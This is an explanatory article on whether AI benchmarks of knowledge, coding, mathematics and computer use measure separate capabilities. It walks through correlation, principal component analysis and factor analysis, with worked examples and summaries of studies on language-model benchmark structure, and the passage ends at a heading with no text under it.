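# Do AI benchmarks of knowledge, coding, mathematics and computer use measure separate capabilities?

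## What the question means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, bugs in real software, contest mathematics or everyday tasks on a desktop computer, and the benchmarks' makers intend them to test different skills. Yet models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. The models may have a single underlying ability that every benchmark measures, or several abilities that developers improve at the same time. The pattern may also come from which models researchers choose to compare. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still counted the question as open in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026).

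The newest results show this pattern. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model it released in November 2026, compares five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on fourteen benchmarks. For ten of these, the page gives a comparable score for a rival company's model, and Fable 5.2 ranks first outright on eight. Those eight include tests of repairing software, reading charts, answering expert-level questions and controlling a simulated robot.

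For a long time, though, AI models were far better at mathematics contests than at operating a desktop program. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The same model completed 47.3% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday desktop computer work, compared with 72.4% for people, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. Both observations can be true, because a model can beat all its rivals at desktop work and still fail most of the tasks.

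### Four kinds of benchmark

Tests of general knowledge look most like school exams. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions across many disciplines, some with images. A question in the style of GPQA might describe a three-step chemical synthesis and list four possible products, one of which is right. The top score on MMLU-Pro is 89.8%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, according to *MMLU-Pro* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The top score on GPQA Diamond is 96.0%, by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced in September 2026. Humanity's Last Exam leaves more room for improvement, with Anthropic reporting 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. Testers call a benchmark saturated when the best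 models score so close to the top that it no longer tells them apart. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists all three exams under "legacy evaluations".

Coding benchmarks give the model a program to change. gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* describes SWE-bench Verified as a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. A typical issue might report that a calendar library returns the wrong weekday for dates before 1900. The model receives the whole code base, edits it, and passes if a set of tests then runs correctly. Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026). Scores are lower on harder successors. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks and gives no credit for a change that fails any essential check; Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on it. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model works through typed commands, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in OpenAI's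 September comparison, at 57.9%.

In mathematics, each AIME paper has fifteen problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. An easy problem in this style is to count the three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 10 (there are 54). FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, has much harder problems, up to research level, with answers that a program can check. The best models now score close to the maximum on both tests. On Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6%, up from 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model.

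Computer use means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard or through a browser. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a working Linux desktop. A task might require opening a spreadsheet of sales, adding a column of monthly totals and saving the result in a particular folder. A script then inspects the files. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results from August 2026, ranks a specialised agent first, at 90.2%, and lists Claude Fable 5, a general model, at 86.0%. On OSWorld 2.1, a newer and harder version, Fable 5.2 scores 89.3%, counting partial credit. WebArena tests browser work on copies of ordinary websites, such as finding a cancelled order in an online shop. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 completed 67.3% of the tasks in WebArena's Verified edition. OpenAI left the test out of its computer-use results for GPT-6 Astra.

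Exams and contest problems are similar kinds of test. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old format as text-only tasks that have easily graded output and take human experts several hours at most. Computer use is different because the model has to navigate an image of a screen and carry out many steps in order. Vision alone could explain part of the old gap between computer use and the other tests. In spring 2026, Epoch's staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. A general index may not show this kind of weakness. Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index from nine mainly text-based evaluations, none of which requires the model to operate a desktop by sight. The one that covers business software has the model use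 it through programming interfaces.

### Scores, capabilities and correlation

A capability is what a model can do across a range of tasks. Researchers infer it from benchmark scores rather than observing it directly, and those scores also depend on several things besides the model.

One of them is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in another. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0% respectively. It would be odd to say that switching the harness changed the model's capability.

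The scoring rule matters about as much. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on Anthropic's modified version of OSWorld 2.0 when partly finished tasks earned credit, and 41.7% when only complete tasks counted, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*. An employer would probably care more about the lower figure. Some test questions are also faulty. A review cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A model's training data may also have included the questions or answers.

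Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Take a group of models and two benchmarks. For each model, note how far its score on each benchmark lies above or below the group's average. If the models that are above average on one benchmark are above average on the other, and by proportionate amounts, the correlation is close to 1. If a model's place on one benchmark gives no hint of its place on the other, the correlation is near 0, and if the models that are strong on one are weak on the other, it is negative. The usual formula is

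r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x and y are one model's two scores, x̄ and ȳ are the group averages, and the sums run over all the models.

For example, the correlation between FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) and OSWorld 2.1 (computer use), calculated from Anthropic's November figures for five models, is about 0.52. Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 take the first two places on both tests, which raises the correlation, while Fable 5.1 comes last in coding and third in computer use, which lowers it. Five models are far too few to support a conclusion, and the relevant studies use many more.

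The formula contains only distances from the average. If every model's score on one benchmark rose by ten points, or was cut in half, r would stay the same. A correlation therefore doesn't measure how good the models are.

### Three senses of "separate"

People who ask whether mathematics and computer use are separate capabilities may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

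Two skills are *separable across models* if models rank differently on them. For example, in OpenAI's September comparison, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6% to 87.8%) but lower on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% to 65.0%). A single reversal between two strong models is weak evidence, since either developer may have put more work into one of the tests. Testing for separability properly requires correlations across many models. If all the correlations are high, statisticians can summarise them with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation the tests share.

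Two skills are *separable in training* if work on one leaves the other unchanged. For example, if a developer trains a model on thousands of recorded desktop sessions and its OSWorld score rises while its AIME score stays the same, computer use and mathematics are separable in this sense. Published scores rarely show whether skills are separable, because a new release usually reflects many changes at once. All fourteen scores on Anthropic's page rose between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which could have resulted from one general improvement or fourteen separate efforts. Epoch AI considers it a serious possibility that companies may procure training data domain by domain so that each release improves everywhere, in which case the correlation between scores has no deeper cause.

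The size of the gains is a little more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, points out that Fable 5.2 improves on Opus 5.5 only slightly on some benchmarks and greatly on others. The difference is two points on OSWorld 2.1 and more than twenty-five on the robot simulation. This is hard to reconcile with a single ability that moves every score by the same amount. But a test near its ceiling leaves little room for gains whether it measures a separate ability or a shared one, which weakens the comparison.

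Two skills are *separate in level* if AI reaches human performance on them at different times. GPT-5.2's scores on the AIME and OSWorld-Verified are an example. Skills can be separate in this sense even when scores on them are highly correlated, as the invented numbers below illustrate. These are percentage scores for five successive models and for a group of people who took the same tests.

| | Knowledge | Coding | Mathematics | Computer use |
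|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Model B | 52 | 35 | 33 | 10 |
| Model C | 65 | 52 | 50 | 16 |
| Model D | 78 | 67 | 70 | 21 |
| Model E | 90 | 84 | 86 | 27 |
| People | 75 | 70 | 60 | 75 |

The five models come in the same order on all four tests, and every pair of tests correlates above 0.99. In the first sense, then, the tests do not measure separate capabilities, since a model's mathematics score predicts its computer-use score to within a point or so. Yet Model E comfortably beats people at knowledge, coding and mathematics, while scoring little more than a third of what they score at computer use. If every model's computer-use score were tripled, Model E would rise to 81, above the human 75, and the correlations would not change. A researcher who saw only the correlations could not tell whether AI had overtaken people at computer use or was still far behind.

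Skill levels can rise quickly. On OSWorld-Verified, OpenAI's models went from 47.3% with GPT-5.2 to 75.0% with GPT-5.4, passing the human score of 72.4% in March 2026. By that test, the gap in level between contest mathematics and computer use has closed. But computer use looks much less advanced by the strict score of 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0. "Human level" always refers to a particular set of tasks, scoring rule and group of people, so a claim that two skills differ in level is only as reliable as the tests behind it.

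### Why the answer matters to forecasters

Many forecasters want to know when AI agents will be able to do remote work, meaning jobs that a person can do entirely from a computer. Such a job usually draws on several skills. A bookkeeper reads correspondence, reasons about figures and operates accounting software, and an agent that fails at any of these cannot take over the job. If T stands for the date at which AI becomes good enough at a skill, then roughly

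T(job) = the latest of T(reading), T(reasoning), T(operating software).

If there is one underlying ability, these dates are linked. A forecaster could follow any good benchmark, preferably one that is cheap to run, and use past data to work out what a given score implies for the rest. This is part of the appeal of single scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, and the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. If there are several abilities, the slowest to improve may determine the date, and an average over all of them can rise for years while AI still can't do the job.

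The invented table shows how far apart the two forecasts can be. Someone who follows mathematics sees Model D pass the human score and may conclude that remote work is close. But computer use gains about five and a half points with each model, and at that pace it would take nine more models after Model E to reach 75. The near-perfect correlation is of limited help here, because mathematics would reach 100% with the next model, when computer use was at about 32%. After that, a forecaster couldn't use the mathematics test to judge how far computer use still had to go. FrontierMath, at 97.6%, is now close to that limit.

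Whether skills can be trained separately also matters for the forecast, because it affects how long a past relation between two scores will last. If progress in mathematics automatically improves computer use, the relation should be fairly stable. If each skill needs its own data and staff, the relation reflects how companies have divided their effort so far, and it could change within a single release once a company decides that desktop work is the most profitable use of that effort. Epoch AI guesses that fast, reliable computer use will bring another rise in adoption, which would give companies a reason to shift their effort towards it.

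Ranking high on a general scale has not yet meant that a model is ready for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of the ECI.

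## How factor analysis turns scores into capabilities

The statistical methods for this question come from the study of schoolchildren. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman obtained rankings of the boys at a preparatory school in four subjects and in musical talent. He also tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. His main results rest on the 22 boys who took music lessons. He calculated the correlation between every pair of measures:

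| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every test in a set correlates positively with every other. The boys who did well in classics, for example, also tended to hear fine differences in pitch, even though Latin lessons do not train anyone to compare musical notes.

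Spearman concluded that every measure depends, to a different degree, on one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The strength of a test's dependence is called its loading. If the tests share nothing else, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72, and tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.5 correlate at 0.45. This would explain why the numbers in the table get smaller towards the bottom and the right.

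The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance (the spread of its scores) that comes from the common function. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman put this share at 99% for classics, 74% for mathematics and 49% for music. He made a rougher estimate of 19% for telling weights apart, which he tested on other children. A test can therefore belong to a positive manifold and still depend mostly on something other than the common function.

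Spearman also found that closely related subjects share something extra. Two Latin papers correlated at 0.66 and two French papers at 0.71, while the Latin papers correlated with the French ones at 0.59 on average. He estimated the correlation between what the Latin papers had in common and what the French papers had in common:

0.59 / √(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86

If a single function had produced all the correlations, the result would have been 1 rather than 0.86. Squaring 0.86 gives 74%, so about a quarter of what each pair had in common was specific to that language. Researchers now look for the same kind of remainder in AI benchmarks.

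### From a table of scores to a component

The analysis starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used 39 models and 14 benchmarks. More than half of the cells were empty, partly because early models were never run on the later benchmarks. Krakauer calculated the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from the models that had scores on both, and required at least five such models.

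The researcher first standardises each test's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, so that every test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The results, like the correlations, therefore don't show how high or low the scores on a test were overall.

The correlations between the standardised columns form a square table, the correlation matrix, with 1s on the diagonal because every test correlates perfectly with itself. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance. This weighted sum is the first component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of the matrix. The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on,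 until there are as many components as tests.

Suppose that knowledge, coding, mathematics and computer use all correlate with each other at 0.73. The value is realistic: Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites it as the average between benchmarks in an analysis of 591 language models. Because the four tests are interchangeable here, the best weights are equal, at ½ each. To find the variance of the sum, multiply each of the sixteen entries in the matrix by the weights of its two tests and add the results:

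(4 × 1 + 12 × 0.73) × ¼ = 3.19

Four standardised tests have a total variance of 4, so the first component, with an eigenvalue of 3.19, accounts for 80% of it. The other three components have eigenvalues of 0.27 each. They represent contrasts such as "better at coding than at knowledge", which vary little because models good at one are usually good at the other.

The baseline for the 80% is 25%, the equal share of the variance that each of the four components would hold if the tests were entirely unrelated. For comparison, the first component of Spearman's six measures has an eigenvalue of about 4.10, which is 68% of the total against a baseline of 17%.

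A test's loading on a component is the correlation between the two, and equals the test's weight multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. Here it is ½ × √3.19, or 0.89, for every test. Some researchers report the weights and call them loadings, which can mislead anyone comparing studies. Krakauer's loadings of 0.44 to 0.46 for five benchmarks are weights, and on the usual scale they are above 0.9. Each model's score on the component is the weighted sum of its standardised results, and a single "general capability" number for a model can be just this score.

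### How factor analysis differs from PCA

PCA summarises whatever is in the table, including faulty questions, odd answer formats and luck. Factor analysis starts from a model of how the scores arose. With one factor, it is

z = a·g + e

where z is a model's standardised score on a test, a is the test's loading, g is the model's position on the factor, and e is everything that affects this test and none of the others. The last term includes both measurement error and any skill that only this test requires. As Kearns points out, PCA amounts to the same equation with e fixed at zero, so that quirks of individual benchmarks end up in the estimates of capability.

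The first example shows the difference. In the factor model, two tests with the same loading a correlate at a², so a² is 0.73 and the common factor accounts for 73% of the variance, compared with 80% in PCA. The first component is a combination of the four tests, so it also includes a quarter of the 27% of variance that is unique to each test, which adds the extra seven points. The gap shrinks as the number of tests grows, but many studies of AI use only a handful of benchmarks.

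In an exploratory factor analysis, every test may load on every factor, and the researcher looks at which tests load heavily on each factor before naming it. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which tests may load on which factor, then checks how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations. The names call for some caution in both cases, because a factor with high loadings on three mathematics contests could reflect mathematical ability or skill at problems that have one short, checkable answer.

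### A dominant factor can hide a distinct skill

Now suppose that knowledge, coding and mathematics correlate with each other at 0.8, but each correlates with computer use at only 0.4.

| | Knowledge | Coding | Mathematics | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Computer use | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

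The eigenvalues are 2.86, 0.74, 0.2 and 0.2. The first component still explains 71% of the variance, not far below the 80% in the first example, and every test loads positively on it. Someone who saw only the 71% might well conclude that all four tests measure one ability.

The loadings tell a different story:

| | Loading on first component | Variance explained by first component | Variance explained by second component |
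|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, coding, mathematics (each) | 0.91 | 84% | 3% |
| Computer use | 0.59 | 35% | 65% |

The 71% is an average over four tests, three of which are similar. The first component explains only about 35% of the variance in computer use scores, and the second component is almost entirely computer use.

The 35% figure overstates how well the general component predicts computer use, because PCA builds that component partly from the computer-use score itself. The best combination of the other three scores explains just 18% of the differences between models in computer use. Factor analysis gives a similar figure. Loadings of 0.89 for the first three tests and 0.45 for computer use reproduce every correlation in the matrix exactly. Squaring 0.45 shows that the common factor explains 20% of the differences in computer use, almost the same share that Spearman estimated for telling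 weights apart.

This exact fit makes it hard to settle the question with four tests. A one-factor model describes the matrix perfectly, but it puts the remaining 80% of the variance in computer use into the error term. That 80% could be a real skill that the other tests don't require or noise from a badly made benchmark, and a single test of computer use isn't enough to tell which.

### How many factors to keep

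PCA always produces as many components as there are tests, so researchers need a rule for deciding which ones matter. The most popular rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single test does. In the second example, the rule keeps the first component and drops the second, which has an eigenvalue of 0.74 but captures most of the variation in computer use.

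With real data, the rule usually makes the opposite mistake and gives too many factors. Chance produces some correlation between tests in any limited sample, and this pushes the first few eigenvalues above 1. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, generated scores for unrelated tests, where the correct number of factors is zero. With eight or more tests, the rule gave more than two factors every time. In theory, with J unrelated tests and n test-takers, the largest eigenvalue can reach about (1 + √(J/n))². For ten tests and 300 test-takers that is 1.4, and it rises as the sample shrinks. This matters for AI benchmarks, where a study may have only twenty or thirty models.

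Parallel analysis corrects for this. *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis* (Horn, 1965) introduced the method, which uses random numbers to estimate how much of each eigenvalue comes from sampling error. In the version that Braeken and van Assen recommend, a researcher generates many tables of unrelated scores, each the same size as the real table, and calculates their eigenvalues. The researcher keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the first eigenvalues from the random tables, then tests the second eigenvalue against the random second eigenvalues, and so on, stopping at the first one that falls short. When Braeken and van Assen applied this method to unrelated tests, it correctly found no factors about 95% of the time.

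Parallel analysis would still miss computer use as a separate factor in the second example, because the second eigenvalue of 0.74 is below the one from random tables, which is around 1 or slightly above. Braeken and van Assen explain why the method misses factors that correlate strongly and have few tests each. The eigenvalues must add up to the number of tests, so a large first factor leaves little variance for the second. The random tables have no large first factor, so their second eigenvalue sets too high a threshold. In one illustration, parallel analysis found only one factor in data that Braeken and van Assen generated for 200 test-takers from four factors, which correlated at 0.6 and had five tests each.

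Their own method lowers the threshold for each later factor according to how much variance remains after the earlier ones, and it found all four. But the threshold never falls below 1, partly to keep out factors that rest on a single test, so this method would also keep only one factor in the four-test example.

More tests of the neglected skill are a better remedy than a cleverer rule. Suppose a researcher adds two more computer-use benchmarks, which correlate at 0.8 with the first and with each other, and at 0.4 with everything else. There are now two groups of three tests, and the first two eigenvalues are

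1 + 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.8

1 + 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.4 = 1.4

The other four are 0.2 each. The second factor now passes the eigenvalue rule easily, though the models and the old correlations have not changed. The number of factors a study finds therefore depends partly on which benchmarks it includes, and a collection without desktop tests cannot produce a computer-use factor.

The six-test example also meets Kearns's two conditions for giving a capability its own name. Tests of the same skill should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than they correlate with tests of other skills (discriminant validity). If a model's score on one mathematics benchmark predicted its score on a geography quiz as well as its score on another mathematics benchmark, there would be little reason to name a separate mathematical ability. The first example, where every correlation is 0.73,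 gives no reason to name any of its four skills separately.

### Rival structures

A researcher who finds more than one factor still has to decide how the factors relate to each other and to the tests. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main possibilities as competing models of benchmark scores. The table below applies these models to the six-test example, in which tests correlate at 0.8 within a group and 0.4 across groups.

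| Structure | How the scores arise | Does it fit the six tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each skill has its own factor, and the factors are unrelated | No. Correlations across groups would be 0 |
| One factor | A general factor affects every test, and nothing else is shared | No. It cannot produce both 0.8 and 0.4 |
| Correlated factors | Each skill has its own factor, and the factors correlate | Yes, if the two factors correlate at 0.5 |
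| Hierarchical | A general factor affects the skill factors, which affect the tests | Yes, if it accounts for half the variance of each skill factor |
| Bifactor | Each test depends directly on a general factor and also on a specific factor for its group | Yes, if each test is 40% general, 40% specific and 20% unique |

The first two structures give the simple answers, that the benchmarks measure entirely separate capabilities or that they all measure the same one, and neither reproduces the correlations here. The other three reproduce them perfectly but can be described quite differently. From the same correlations, one researcher could correctly report two related abilities without mentioning a general one, while another could correctly report a general ability with two specialisms.

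Even the shares in the bifactor row are only one of several possible solutions. The correlations between the two groups of tests determine the product of the groups' general loadings, but not each loading separately. The general factor could equally account for 80% of the variance in the knowledge, coding and mathematics tests and 20% in the computer-use tests, which would make it hard to distinguish from "ability at text-based tests". Adding a third group of tests, for example on interpreting images, would help to determine each loading.

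*Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment*, a study of school testing in China, describes the hierarchical model as a more constrained version of the bifactor model. In a hierarchical model, general ability affects a test only through the skill factor, so the ratio of general to specific influence must be the same for every test in a group. A bifactor model drops this requirement, so OSWorld could, for example, depend mostly on general ability while WebArena depends mostly on something specific to computer use.

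For human intelligence tests, the evidence favours the looser structure, the bifactor model. In *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, Cucina and Byle (2017) found that it fitted better than the higher-order model in more than 90% of comparisons, across 58 datasets covering 1.7 million test-takers. But part of that advantage is automatic, because a model with fewer constraints can always match the data at least as closely.

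In their study of more than 4,000 language models, Hardy and colleagues checked in two ways whether a structure fit well only because it was flexible. They tested how well each structure predicted answers that they had held back. They also shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random and refitted the structures, since a structure that fits shuffled questions just as well does so because it is flexible. The most flexible structure, a bifactor model whose specific factors may correlate with each other, came closest to the observed correlations but predicted the held-back answers much worse than the ordinary bifactor model did.

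### A summary or a cause

Even if a general factor passes all of these checks, it may be only what Krakauer calls "psychometric g", a statistical regularity in test scores, rather than "psychological g", a single capacity that causes the tests to correlate. Similarly, a consumer price index usually rises when the prices of bread, rent and fuel do, but it doesn't cause those prices to rise. Psychologists have proposed several ways in which a positive manifold could arise without any general ability. For instance, each test could draw on a different mixture of many small skills, with some skills shared between tests.

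Researchers can make a causal claim without noticing when they choose a method. Hardy and colleagues draw the ordinary average of benchmark scores with arrows running from the tests to the average, because the average is calculated from the scores. They draw a common factor with arrows running from the factor to the tests. A researcher who fits a factor model has therefore assumed that a common cause exists. A good fit shows that this assumption is compatible with the correlations, but other structures often are too, as the six-test example illustrates.

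The two readings lead to different predictions about training. If the general factor in the four-test example is a cause, anything that raises it should raise all the test scores in proportion to their loadings, so for every 0.89 standard deviations gained in mathematics, computer use should gain 0.45. If the factor is only a summary, a developer could improve computer use without changing mathematics. The model's score on the first component would still rise, because computer use has a weight of 0.35 in the sum, so a higher general score doesn't prove that the model has improved generally.

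Correlations can also change when test-takers choose where to put their effort. Spearman noticed that marks at Columbia University correlated less strongly than those at his preparatory school, and suggested that the university students were concentrating on the subjects that suited their plans. He argued that researchers looking for natural correlations should study pupils who are on roughly equal terms in every subject. AI models are far from meeting this condition. As Krakauer notes, each one is an attempt to improve on its predecessors, and laboratories know which benchmarks their models will face.

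## The evidence for one dominant factor

Researchers began applying these methods to language models in 2023. Almost all have found that scores on different tests correlate positively, and most have found one factor far larger than the rest. Their estimates of how much of the variance it explains range from about half to more than nine tenths.

### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models from the GPT-3 era (2020 to early 2023) on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests for language models. The tasks included summarising news articles, solving school word problems and predicting the next words of tweets. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.56.

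They chose three factors using a rule that balances fit against simplicity. They interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (predicting the next word in ordinary text, 31%) and reasoning (17%). They concluded that language models' capabilities "are not monolithic".

The three factors correlate with each other, so a general factor could still lie behind them. The correlation is 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling. If one general factor produced these correlations, as in Spearman's model, each would be the product of two loadings. The loadings would be 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling, which would make the general factor identical to comprehension. But 29 models are too few to settle this. The 95% confidence interval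 for the lowest correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53, and the three-factor model reproduced the observed correlations poorly. However, a second analysis, using a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, found much the same three groups of tasks.

The sharpest contrast was between reasoning and language modelling. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). Later studies mostly use tests in which a model answers questions or completes tasks, so they provide little evidence about language modelling, which was the most clearly separate skill in 2023.

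Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a far larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They collected results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Nine of their twelve tests consisted of MMLU questions on subjects such as law, health, history and algebra. The other three covered school mathematics, common sense and reading. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73 and ranging from 0.35 to 0.99.

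Ilić and Gignac expected to find four abilities (reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and mathematics) beneath a general factor. That model failed because it produced impossible negative variances. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model also fitted badly. A bifactor model did fit, with a general factor behind all twelve tests and a smaller one behind the knowledge and reading tests. The general factor explained 66% of the variance. Because they arrived at this structure after seeing the data, and had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained, the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

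The pattern is stronger than in people, whose scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average and whose general factor explains 40% to 50% of the variance. One reason is that AI tests can be very long, which reduces the influence of luck. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people. Their tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human intelligence test, with nothing on spatial ability. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, since even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard intelligence test, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

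### Newer models and harder tests

Epoch AI has calculated correlations between newer benchmarks, including FrontierMath. It used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models, because scores bunch together as a test approaches saturation. The median across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. When Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

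One passage on Epoch AI's web page swaps the two medians, and the page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. The order given here is almost certainly right, because Epoch AI's newsletter uses it too and the web page describes correlations as "nearly as high across benchmark categories as they are within categories", which makes sense only if the within-category median is higher. The newsletter also gives the number of benchmarks as 15.

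Spearman's calculation for Latin and French gives a sense of how distinct the categories are:

0.68 / √(0.79 × 0.79) = 0.86

Spearman found the same figure for the two languages. Squaring it suggests that about a quarter of what benchmarks in the same category have in common is specific to that category. The estimate is rough because it uses medians and some pairs of benchmarks share only five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The median over about a hundred pairs is more reliable than any single entry.

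Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a PCA in which the first component explained about half of the variance in scores. That is less than the 75% or so expected for fifteen tests that all correlate at 0.73, but the component was far larger than any in random data. Its weights were all positive, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.28 for a practice version of the AIME, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it estimated the missing scores from similar models.

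Epoch lists the twelve benchmarks with the highest weights. OSWorld and OSUniverse, which both test desktop work, are not among them, so neither can have a weight above 0.19. Both have more weight in the second component, which was barely distinguishable from chance.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on Artificial Analysis' results for 156 models and ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Six of the ten loadings show the range:

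| Benchmark | What the model does | Loading | Variance explained by the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.94 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves programming problems | 0.93 | 86% |
| AIME 2025 | Solves contest mathematics | 0.87 | 76% |
| Terminal-Bench | Works through typed commands | 0.83 | 70% |
| τ-bench | Serves customers, using software tools | 0.82 | 67% |
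| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert-level questions | 0.77 | 59% |

Even scores on the two agent tests, Terminal-Bench and τ-bench, depend mostly on the shared factor. Humanity's Last Exam has the lowest loading, perhaps because many of the 156 models score so low on it that the differences between their scores are largely luck.

Haznitrama and colleagues take the result to mean that current benchmarks are largely redundant. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, based on Raven's matrices, the model must find the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. In the second, it must search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes it has already ruled out. In the third, it must sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Each test has text and image versions.

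Across ten models, the combined score on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that the general factor extends beyond exams and programming, since the new tests resemble neither. But with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.97.

The image version of the pattern test was an exception, with a correlation of 0.09. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, solved 49% of these puzzles and GPT-5 solved 28%, while people average 81%. Again the sample is small, and the result is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.68. The same puzzles correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, but that figure comes from only six models. It drops to about 0.65 without Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 when none of the others reached 10%.

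The box-searching test is closer to computer use. In its image version, the model has to give the column and row of the box to open, much as an agent has to give the point on a screen to click. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.98 out of 1 on the hard text version and 0.005 on the hard image version, where about 100 of its 144 guesses were for places with no box. A model can evidently reason well about a task and still fail at it when working from an image.

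Agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps with tools, also show a dominant factor. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed eight models on 54 benchmarks, all run in the same harness. The first component explained 74% of the variance, well above the roughly 25% that chance alone could produce with so few models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

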